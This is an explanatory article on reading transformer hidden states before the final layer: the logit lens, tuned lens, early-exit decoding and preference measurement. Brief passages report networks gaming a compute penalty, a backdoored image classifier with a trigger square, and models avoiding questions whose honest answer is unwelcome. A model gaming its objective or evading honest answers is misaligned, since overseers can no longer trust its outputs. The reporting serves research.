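# Early exit and layer-wise prediction in transformers: reading a model's preferences before the final layer

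## How a transformer turns hidden states into a prediction

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The prediction comes from the last layer's vector, but every earlier layer produces a vector of the same length, so the part of the network that converts the last vector into a prediction can also be applied to the earlier ones. Engineers use this to save computation by building networks that can stop before the last layer, which is called early exit. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, use it to track how a prediction changes from layer to layer and to see which of several answers the model gives the highest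 probability at each one. Some of them also search the same vectors for signs of what a model prefers when it chooses between tasks or outcomes.

### From text to hidden states

Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the prompt "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through the smallest GPT-2 model, which has about 124 million parameters. The next word should be "sister". A tokenizer splits the text into ten tokens, nine words and a comma, and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 strings. The last token, "her", has index 607.

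The model then looks up each index in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for one token position after a given layer, so this prompt has ten hidden states at every depth. The model computes the next word from the hidden state for "her".

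On its own, that vector contains nothing about aunts or mothers. GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, which generates text from left to right, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The attention block in each layer gathers this information. At "her", an attention head compares that position's query vector with the key vector of every position so far, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down.

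Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out the arithmetic. With $a_\ell$ for the attention update in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the feed-forward update, and with the normalisation inside each layer left out, one layer performs

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

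and a model with $L$ layers ends with

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

The final hidden state in GPT-2 is a sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, twelve attention updates and twelve feed-forward updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

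### From the final hidden state to probabilities

Two operations remain, and together they make up the language model head. The first is a normalisation that brings the vector to a standard scale. Many recent models use the form given in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), $N(h) = \Gamma h / r(h)$, where $r(h)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. (GPT-2 has an older variant that also subtracts the mean.) The other operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

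$$z_w = \frac{1}{r(h_L)} \Big[ \langle \Gamma u_w, h_0 \rangle + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \langle \Gamma u_w, a_k + m_k \rangle \Big].$$

Every block therefore raises or lowers the score of "sister" by a definite amount. The divisor $r(h_L)$ is the same for all tokens, so it can widen or narrow the gaps between their scores but cannot change their order. The blocks' contributions are not independent, because each block computes its update from what the stream held at that point. A later block may depend on an early update that adds nothing directly to the score of "sister".

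The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. Only differences between logits count, because a constant added to all of them cancels. If "sister" scores two units above "friend" at $\tau = 1$, it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, whatever the other 50,255 tokens score. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability.

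### Why the right size does not guarantee the right format

Vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so every hidden state in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and the language model head takes 768 entries. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the consequence explicit by splitting the sum at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, N\Big( h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k) \Big).$$

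The formula still gives every token a score if the later updates are set to zero. The logit lens decodes an intermediate state in this way, using the model's own unchanged head.

Applying the unembedding matrix to a hidden state before any layer has acted on it can return the current word in one model and a guess at the next word in another. The Calvin University demonstration does this with the state above "her" in GPT-2. The top tokens are "her", "herself" and "hers", followed by variants of "she"; "sister" is not among the first ten. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a state that still consists mostly of the embedding of "her" scores highest against "her" and related words. Elhage and colleagues point out that the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, and that the direct path from one to the other tends to capture which word commonly follows which,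 as "Obama" follows "Barack".

The deeper difficulty is that ordinary training fits the head only to final states and doesn't reward intermediate states for being readable by it. According to Elhage and colleagues, embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a small share of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. At layer 6, the information that determines the answer could be in those other dimensions and barely affect the logits computed from that layer.

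Belrose and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. First, the later updates may not average to zero. If they don't, the head may rely on their average as a constant, and a hidden state without it is unlike any the head received in training. Second, the directions that encode the same information can change from layer to layer, which the researchers call representational drift. In Pythia 12B, an open model, they compared how the entries of the hidden states vary together at different layers, and found that the patterns were less similar the further apart the layers were. Layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions with so much variance that they dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

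The residual connection limits drift because it carries each state forward intact unless a block changes it, so late states should already be close to the final format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports results consistent with this in Anthropic's Claude models. In the last several layers, direct decoding agreed closely with a method that corrects for the effect of subsequent layers, but the two diverged in earlier layers.

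### Two meanings of "preference"

When the readout at some layer scores "yes" above "no", papers say that the model prefers "yes" at that layer. "Prefers" can mean two things here, and papers often don't distinguish them.

An answer preference is how strongly a readout favours one candidate answer token over the others at a given layer. The term does not imply that the answer matters to the model. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) measured preferences at the final output. They asked models for a number between 1 and 30, so that all thirty answers were equally valid, and computed how each model divided its probability among them. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a share of 0.79, while Qwen3-8B gave 0.53 to 15 and 0.47 to 17. Huang and Liu call this allocation a context-dependent preference, because a different opening phrase before the number can change it.

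An evaluative preference is a model's consistent tendency to choose or rate one outcome or task above another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, illustrate the difference between description and evaluation with ice cream, which one can represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). To measure preferences, they offer a model two tasks at a time, let it choose which to complete, and fit a number to each task, called its utility, that best accounts for the choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used a similar design on 20 models but required each model to start the task it picked, so that the choice had a consequence. They also randomised the order of the options and subtracted each model's estimated bias towards a position, which was large in several models. After this correction,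 all 20 models still avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

This definition depends heavily on the word "consistent", because a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no ranking of the three. Wang and colleagues count how often such cycles occur and find fewer of them in more capable models. The remaining cycles need not be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may mix several orderings, each coherent by itself, much as a majority vote can produce a cycle even when every voter is consistent.

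Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling from a softmax is identical to a standard economic model of choice. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. When the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the utilities. The logits take the place of these utilities in a language model, so the difference between two logits has the form of a difference between two utilities.

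Not every answer preference is an evaluative one. The identity holds for any softmax, so it applies to the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" after "The capital of France is" as well as to a gap between two investments, though the first gap reflects what the model has learned about France. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether preferences are stable. They had twelve models choose between assets with different returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models avoided assets that were worse on both counts. But moving an asset to another place in the menu could change its score, and so could adding a third asset that no sensible investor would pick. The ranking mostly stayed the same under these changes, but the size of the gaps did not, which is a problem for reading strength of preference from logits at any layer.

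### Comparing distributions and testing hidden states

Research on intermediate layers relies throughout on one measure and two experimental methods.

KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It is zero only when the two agree on every token, and its value depends on which one is the reference. If the final layer gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while an intermediate readout gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with the final layer as reference and 0.51 nats with the intermediate readout as reference.

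A linear probe is a linear predictor, $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$, that a researcher trains on hidden states to recover a chosen label, such as the truth of a sentence or the utility of a task. High accuracy shows that a linear map can extract the information from the hidden states, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the later layers use that information.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. If a state taken from "Alice is my aunt, so my father is her" shifts the output for the original prompt from "sister" towards "brother", the output depends on something in that state.

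### What a researcher can ask of a hidden state

A list of words decoded from layer 20 can answer any of three questions, depending on how the researcher produced it.

Applying the output head to an intermediate hidden state, without any later updates, shows what the model would output if it stopped there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction assuming nothing more enters the residual stream.

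One way to read an intermediate hidden state is to forecast the output the model will produce after the remaining layers have run. Belrose and colleagues train a small map for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between that layer's readout and the model's final distribution. The forecast can be right even when the network has not yet put the answer into a form that the head can decode, because the map can use anything in the state that correlates with the final output.

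To find which words an intermediate state disposes the model to say, Gurnee and colleagues estimate how a small change in that state alters the final-layer states at the same position and at later ones, then average that effect over a thousand prompts. The words may appear later in the text or not at all.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shows how much readings of the same hidden states can differ. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the model is a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3. When the output head was applied directly, the lower layers gave fillers such as "been" and "not"; "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. When the averaged effects of the later layers were included, "spiders" ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. "Spiders" would be wrong as the next word, so a good forecast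 of the output would leave it out, but it names the animal whose number of legs comes next in the sentence.

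## Networks built to stop early

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, even when the token only completes a stock phrase. Early exit avoids this by emitting the token from an intermediate layer. Engineers developed most early-exit techniques between 2016 and 2024. The research also matters for interpretation, because it shows what is needed to make an intermediate layer readable.

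### Deciding when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. Graves let the network update its state several times on the same input before producing an output. After update $n$, an extra unit, the halting unit, outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The result is an average of the outputs at all the updates, weighted by the halting values, so gradient descent can train the halting unit along with the rest of the network. Without a penalty the network would tend to use as many updates as it could. Graves therefore added a charge for computation to the loss,

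$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \mathcal{P},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$, the ponder cost, grows with the number of updates and $\tau$ sets the price.

In one test, the network had to determine whether a vector of 64 entries held an odd number of ones. Its mean error was almost 40% with a single update, compared with 50% for guessing, and fell below 5% with adaptive computation when the time penalty $\tau$ was 0.03 or less. On Wikipedia text, accuracy improved only slightly, though the network used more updates on spaces between words and on the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. The network's behaviour depended heavily on $\tau$, which Graves had to set by trial and error. When Graves penalized the expected number of updates instead, the networks learned to keep the penalty low without stopping early. They put nearly all the halting weight on the first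 update, kept computing, and made the later vectors so large that these still dominated the average.

Language models adopted the early-exit design from image classifiers. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) attached small side classifiers to ordinary image networks. Each side classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the network stops at the first one whose output has entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, below a threshold. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. A small network for handwritten digits classified 94% of test images at its first exit and ran 5.4 times as fast on a CPU, with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer network tested on harder images used its full depth for 45% of them, ran 1.9 times as fast, and lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

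Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used similar classifiers to study what happens to a prediction after it first becomes correct. They say that a network overthinks an input when an internal classifier already has the right answer before the final layer. Usually this only wastes computation. On an easy set of images with ten classes, 95% did not need the full depth. But later layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a harder set with 200 classes, VGG-16 was right about 59% of the images at its final layer, while at least one of its seven classifiers was right for 75%. An exit rule could not recover all of that difference, because it has to pick one of the seven answers without seeing the label. The correct early predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a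 rule that exits when confidence is high tends to send these images on to the layers that get them wrong.

Kaya and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with a planted backdoor, which made it label almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The fourth internal classifier still labeled about 87% of the marked images correctly, compared with about 12% for the final layer. Stopping at the first classifier with a confidence above 0.8 brought accuracy back up to 84%. Language models given false examples in their prompt can similarly produce better answers at intermediate layers than at the last one.

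### Exit heads, losses and confidence scores

In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the model makes a new prediction for each token it writes. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, gave a translation model an output head after each of the six blocks that write the translation. The exit at layer $i$ computes $p_i = \text{softmax}(W_i h_i)$, where the matrices $W_i$ can be separate or shared. A joint loss trains all the exits at once:

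$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \omega_i \mathcal{L}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{L} \omega_i = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative log-probability that exit $i$ gives to the correct next token. Elbayad and colleagues found that equal weights worked well. Every layer receives a gradient from all the exits above it, so this loss reshapes the hidden states of the lower layers as well as the heads that read them. The last layer did not suffer. It scored 36.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, against 35.9 for an ordinary six-block model.

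Researchers also built early-exit versions of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and often serves as a classifier. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these used the softmax probabilities to decide when to stop, while some trained a small exit classifier or predicted the exit in advance. A bad exit in classification affects only one answer, but in text generation it can also affect every later token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

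Schuster and colleagues built a text generator called CALM, after the initials of their paper's title, and compared three confidence scores $c_i$. The softmax gap is the difference between the two highest token probabilities at layer $i$. State similarity is the cosine of the angle between the hidden states after layers $i-1$ and $i$, on the theory that once the state stops changing, the prediction will too. The third score is the output of a linear classifier trained to estimate, from the hidden state, the probability that the top token at layer $i$ matches the top token at the last layer. With each score, the model stops at the first layer where $c_i \geq \lambda$, for some threshold $\lambda$.

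Suppose a 12-layer model with exits after layers 4 and 8 receives the prompt "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". Its score is the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities, and the threshold is 0.6 (the probabilities here are invented). After layer 4, the exit gives "sister" 0.31 and "own" 0.24, a gap of 0.07, so the model runs four more layers. After layer 8, "sister" has 0.78 and "mother" 0.09, a gap of 0.69, so the model emits "sister" and skips layers 9 to 12. With a threshold of 0.75, the same token would have needed all twelve layers. The rule never compares the early answer with the final one, because that would require running the layers the exit is meant to skip.

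A model's prediction does not always move steadily towards its final answer from layer to layer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tracked predictions through the 32 layers of Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, as it completed a Python function. For one token, the top-ranked prediction was already "range" at layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and was "range" again at the end. Exiting at layer 24 would therefore have given a different token from the full model, even though exiting at layer 7 would have given the same one. Tokens in this example needed 23.45 layers on average, and the word "for" at the start of a loop, which ought to be easy to predict, needed all 32. Even a perfect exit rule that used no computation itself could have saved only about 26% of the computation.

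Ordinary training optimizes only the last layer's predictions. To get good predictions from earlier layers, Elhoushi and colleagues skipped layers at random during training, with a probability that rose from zero at the first layer to 10 or 20% at the last. This made the model less dependent on its later layers. They also added an exit loss, which trains each layer's predictions through one shared output head and gives later layers more weight. Applying that loss at every layer in every step slowed training and made the last layer's predictions worse, so they rotated it among the layers.

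Of the three scores in CALM, the softmax gap needed the fewest layers. In translation, with the same limit on how much the output could differ from the full model's, it used an average of 1.76 of the eight layers, compared with 2.84 for state similarity and 2.97 for the trained classifier. But each test of the gap requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one summarisation setting, the model used 2.62 layers per token but performed about twice as many operations as the full decoder. It still ran about 2.6 times as fast, because the hardware can run this test in parallel with the next layer.

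More recent measurements count against replacing confidence computed from the vocabulary scores with signals that take less compute. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) tested several of these signals on an ordinary model with 0.5 billion parameters. A classifier on the hidden state ranked an acceptable early token above an unacceptable one 59 to 75% of the time, compared with 78 to 85% for confidence from the vocabulary scores. The similarity of neighbouring states had almost no correlation with whether an early token was acceptable (between −0.12 and 0.11), so in that model, at least, a hidden state that has nearly stopped changing is weak evidence that the prediction has settled.

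### The states that later tokens need

When the model in the example emits "sister" after layer 8, it skips computing hidden states for layers 9 to 12 at the position of "her". The model then processes "sister" to predict the next word. If that prediction needs all twelve layers, the attention heads in layers 10 to 12 need keys and values at "her" that can only be computed from the skipped states. This missing-state problem does not arise in interpretability work, where the model runs every layer and the researcher only reads the intermediate states.

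Elbayad and colleagues copied each token's last computed state to the layers it skipped, and each of those layers applied its own key and value projections to the copy. They expected the model to need training on such copies, so they trained one version with random exits. To their surprise, a version trained only on complete states did slightly better, even when each token exited at a random layer (35.5 BLEU against 35.3). They suspect this is because residual connections already carry features from lower layers to higher ones.

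Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of copying. They gave CALM a perfect exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's, so that only the copied states could change the text. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model, while CALM used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers per token. When they copied the keys and values directly, instead of letting each layer compute its own from the copied state, the score fell to 23.02. A state from a low layer could therefore replace a higher one, but only if the higher layer computed its own keys and values from it. Both results come from small models with exits trained at every layer, which probably makes states more alike across layers than in an ordinary model.

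Computing the skipped layers later avoids the approximation. *AdaDecode* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) emits a token from an intermediate layer, starts on the next token immediately, and keeps a list of positions with unfinished layers. When a later token reaches those layers, the model processes all the waiting positions together. This adds little time, because a model serving one user spends most of its time moving weights into fast memory, and one transfer can serve several positions. Kaplan describes another recent system, River-LLM, which generates the missing keys and values as a by-product of the exit computation, with reported speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times.

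Once the skipped layers have run, the model also has its full prediction for each early token and can check the guess. Suppose the exit gave the emitted token probability $p_i(t)$ and the last layer gives it $p^*(t)$. Wei and colleagues keep the token with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p^*(t)}{p_i(t)}\right\}.$$

If the exit gave "sister" a probability of 0.8 and the last layer gives it 0.6, the model keeps the token with probability 0.75. After a rejection, the model discards every later token and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the last layer gives more probability than the exit did, in proportion to the difference. This procedure preserves the full model's output distribution. With a confidence threshold of 0.85, about 6% of early tokens failed the check. The method ran up to 1.73 times as fast as ordinary decoding, but only 1.14 times as fast when an 8-billion-parameter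 model generated summaries. On a coding task, removing the check raised the speedup only from 1.51 to 1.64 and lowered the text's consistency with the full model's output from 0.996 to 0.652.

Elhoushi and colleagues also check early tokens, but in fixed batches. The model's first layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers process the whole draft in one pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the full model's output, and uses the full model's token at that position. Drafting and checking share the lower layers and the stored keys and values, so the method doesn't need the separate small model that speculative decoding usually uses to write drafts. The reported speedups range from 1.34 to 2.16 times.

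Elhoushi and colleagues write that decoding a layer with the head is equivalent to exiting there, which is true for a single token whose context has run through the full network but not for a whole text. Kaplan generated every token with a 24-layer model from layer 12, using a fitted readout, and measured the perplexity of the resulting text under the full model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 178 corresponds to choosing evenly among 178 tokens. The layer-12 text had a perplexity of 178, against 1.70 for the full model's own text, and typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Each poorly chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, and the readout is least reliable on text that has begun to lose coherence.

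### How CALM bounds the loss of quality

A threshold applies to one token at a time, while a user cares about the whole text. Schuster and colleagues connect the two with a statistical test. The user chooses a measure of distance $D$ between the early-exit text and the full model's text, scaled from 0 to 1, a tolerance $\delta$, and an accepted risk of failure $\epsilon$. The method then looks for the lowest threshold that satisfies

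$$P\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \leq \delta\Big) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where the outer probability refers to the random choice of the $n$ prompts used for calibration. Those prompts need no labels, because the full model supplies the text for comparison.

The search begins with a high threshold and moves down in small steps. At each threshold $\lambda$ the model writes its answers with early exits, and $\hat{E}(\lambda)$ is their average distance from the full model's answers. The hypothesis to reject is that the true average exceeds $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives a p-value:

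$$p(\lambda) = \exp\left(-2n \max\big(0,\, \delta - \hat{E}(\lambda)\big)^2\right).$$

If $p(\lambda) \leq \epsilon$, the threshold passes and the search continues to the next lower one. The search stops at the first threshold that fails and returns the last one that passed. If none passes, the model runs all its layers.

Suppose there are 500 prompts, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the average distances are 0.18 at a threshold of 0.85 and 0.21 at 0.80. The p-values are 0.007 and 0.20, so the search returns 0.85. The lower threshold also met the tolerance on the sample, but its margin was too small to rule out chance. Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance of accepting a bad one. Testing them in a fixed order prevents this, because the search can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes by chance, which happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.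 In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's.

The threshold also falls as the text grows longer, since an early mistake can affect more of what follows. If reference answers are available, the user can bound the loss of quality measured against them, instead of bounding the difference from the full model's text. With a tolerance of 0.05 on that loss, summarisation used an average of 1.73 of eight layers per token and ran about 3.5 times as fast.

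The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so individual answers can be much worse. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Kaplan shows that the threshold needed can vary widely between kinds of text. The study attached a fitted readout, of the same kind as the tuned lens, halfway up an unmodified 28-layer model and used seven sets of sixty prompts each. Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if it belonged to the smallest set of top tokens that together held 90% of the full model's probability, and required 90% of early tokens to be acceptable. The necessary threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. A single threshold safe for every set therefore had to be 0.98, which let 50% of the tokens in arithmetic answers exit early, compared with 96% at the threshold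 for arithmetic alone. For interpretation, this means a probability of 0.5 at one layer can be good evidence about the final answer in one kind of text and weak evidence in another.

### What the exits cost

The confidence test requires a multiplication by the unembedding matrix. Kaplan estimated that this takes as much computation as 9.2 ordinary layers in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 5.0 with 1.5 billion and 2.4 with 7 billion, because the vocabulary stays the same size while the layers grow. In the smallest model that is 38% of the whole stack, and a token that fails the test needs the multiplication twice. A second exit is therefore rarely worthwhile. Deeper exits gave more accurate tokens but saved less computation. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the estimated speedup fell from 1.45 at layer 10 to 1.26 at layer 21. Kaplan advises placing the exit at the earliest layer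 that meets the required accuracy. On a laptop, a 7-billion-parameter model with an exit at half depth ran 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast as without it.

The loss of quality can be much larger than agreement between tokens suggests. Three models each solved all sixty problems in a new arithmetic set when they ran in full. With an exit at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. A threshold of 0.85 raised these to 11, 34 and 40. Yet in the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 12 at the lower threshold, early tokens had a higher acceptance rate on arithmetic, 87%, than on any of the other six kinds of text. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model wrote a plausible introduction and then gave the distance as 1000 miles. An answer has about two hundred tokens, and perhaps five of them contain the result, so errors in those five barely change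 the average. CALM's bound can miss the same errors if the chosen distance weights all words equally. It would catch them if the user bounded the rate of wrong answers directly.

### Trained exits and untrained layers

Several of these studies also tried using the logit lens as an exit without changing the model. The table compares the results with those of a trained exit.

| Model and exit | Measure | Unchanged head and model | Trained exit | What the training changed |
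|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 of 32 | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 1900 | 8.12 | Whole network |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 of 32 | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 110,000 | 12.2 | Whole network |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, layer 12 of 24 | Share of acceptable tokens | 0.003–0.014 | 0.61–0.78 | Readout only |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exits at several depths | Speed relative to ordinary decoding | 0.84 | 1.51 | Exit heads only |

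The Llama 2 and Llama 3 figures come from Elhoushi and colleagues, the Qwen figures from Kaplan, and the speeds from Wei and colleagues. With the original head, Wei and colleagues' model ran slower than ordinary decoding because that head was almost never confident at intermediate layers. Each of their trained heads multiplies the hidden state by one square matrix before applying the original unembedding. The matrix has about 16 million parameters, compared with half a billion in a separate unembedding. They trained these matrices to minimise the KL divergence from the last layer's distribution.

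The last column matters most for interpretation. In the Qwen and Llama 3.1 experiments the network stayed frozen, so the hidden states were identical with and without the trained readout. They already contained much of the information about the next token, but in a form the original head could not read. A failed direct readout therefore does not mean the model has yet to work out the answer. Training the whole network, by contrast, changes the hidden states. Layer 16 of the retrained Llama 2 may hold a prediction that layer 16 of the original had not yet formed, so reading the retrained model does not show what the original computes. Kaya and colleagues measured this difference in image networks. In one of them, the best internal classifier reached 54.6% accuracy when the network was frozen and 62.2% when the network was trained together with its exits.

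Training a model to exit early can also change its final answers. After retraining, Llama 2 7B had almost the same last-layer perplexity on Wikipedia, but Llama 3 8B fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to save memory, with early exits as a by-product. The method divides a network into modules and trains each on its own next-token loss, without passing gradients between them. Each module except the last predicts through a temporary head made of two transformer blocks and a read-only copy of the final unembedding. Developers would normally discard these heads after training, but Yin and colleagues kept them as exits in a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared these exits with the logit lens on a separate, ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text.

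The SOLO exits, though in a different network, matched the ordinary model's final top token 71 to 75% of the time. The ordinary model's own intermediate layers, read with the logit lens, matched it only 16 to 51% of the time. On a set of 27 prompts, the lens gave perplexities of 1347, 290 and 45.9 at three increasing depths, while the SOLO exits stayed between 28 and 30. At the last layer, however, the ordinary model predicted better despite its poor intermediate readouts, with a perplexity of 19.5 against 27.8 for SOLO.

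A SOLO exit adds two blocks of computation to the layer it reads. In a smaller experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the heads and decoded each module's output directly with the model's final head. They compared the top tokens with those from the logit lens on an ordinary model at the same depth. SOLO's top tokens matched 60 to 75% of the time from the first module on. In models whose modules had each trained to predict the next token through a private unembedding, agreement stayed between 10 and 25% until the last module. The logit lens is itself an untrained readout, so these figures measure similarity, not accuracy. They suggest that a state becomes readable to a particular head by training through that head, and that training it to predict the next token is not enough.

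Layers not trained for early exit do better on multiple-choice questions, which compare only a few candidates, than on perplexity, which tests a prediction against the entire vocabulary. In tests by Elhoushi and colleagues, the unmodified Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 507 on Wikipedia at layer 20 of 40 but still scored 49.2% on MMLU, against 55.2% at its last layer. This suggests that an intermediate layer can be used to compare two answers in some models, though Llama 3 8B scored only 27.6% at half depth, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Scores above chance can also mislead. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, four unmodified Llama models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters all scored 62.2% or 62.3% at half depth. Such different models are unlikely to understand the passages equally well, so their middle layers probably favoured the same answer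 to nearly every question.

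## Applying the language model head to an intermediate layer

The logit lens is the simplest way to read an intermediate layer because it needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. Nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post about GPT-2. The readouts mostly made sense in that model. In some later models, the same procedure returns the input word or tokens unrelated to the text, and small differences in implementation can change which word ranks highest.

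### The procedure

For a given text, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the whole model on the text.
2. Save the hidden state after each layer, at every position of interest.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved state.
4. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix and rank the tokens by score, with a softmax if probabilities are needed.

In one formula, the intermediate prediction at layer $\ell$ is

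$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_\ell)\big).$$

Researchers usually display the results as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell shows the top token, and the cell's colour encodes one number. *PatchLens* (2026) lists probability, rank and entropy as the options for that number.

The last two steps can run after the model has finished generating text. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) apply the lens to models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by saving only the hidden states during generation and decoding them in batches afterwards. With 80 layers and 8,192 entries per vector, the states for 1,500 tokens take up about 2 gigabytes, far less than scores for the whole vocabulary at every layer would.

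The state after layer 10 does not depend on any later layer, even though the whole model has run, so applying the language model head to it is equivalent to deleting every later layer's update.

Belrose and colleagues deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Deleting the first layer did serious damage, but deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Applying the language model head at layer 10 deletes 22 layers at once, and their combined effect can be large even if the model performs well without any single one.

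### An example with three words

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and the vocabulary has three words. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the", and there is no normalisation. After some layer the state is (1, 2). Multiplying it by each row gives logits of 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1.5 for "the", so the lens gives "dog" a probability of

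$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{1} + e^{2} + e^{1.5}} = \frac{7.39}{14.59} \approx 0.51.$$

A later layer then adds (3, −1). The state becomes (4, 1), the logits become 4, 1 and 2.5, and the model outputs "cat" with a probability of 79%. The lens's earlier reading was still correct, because the model would have output "dog" without this last update, which may have brought in information from an earlier word.

If the later layer instead always swaps the two entries, it adds $(h_2 - h_1,\; h_1 - h_2)$, which is (1, −1) in this case. The state becomes (2, 1), and the model outputs "cat" with a probability of 51%.

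| State | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), read with the lens | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| (4, 1), after the update (3, −1) | 78.6% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| (2, 1), after the swap | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% |

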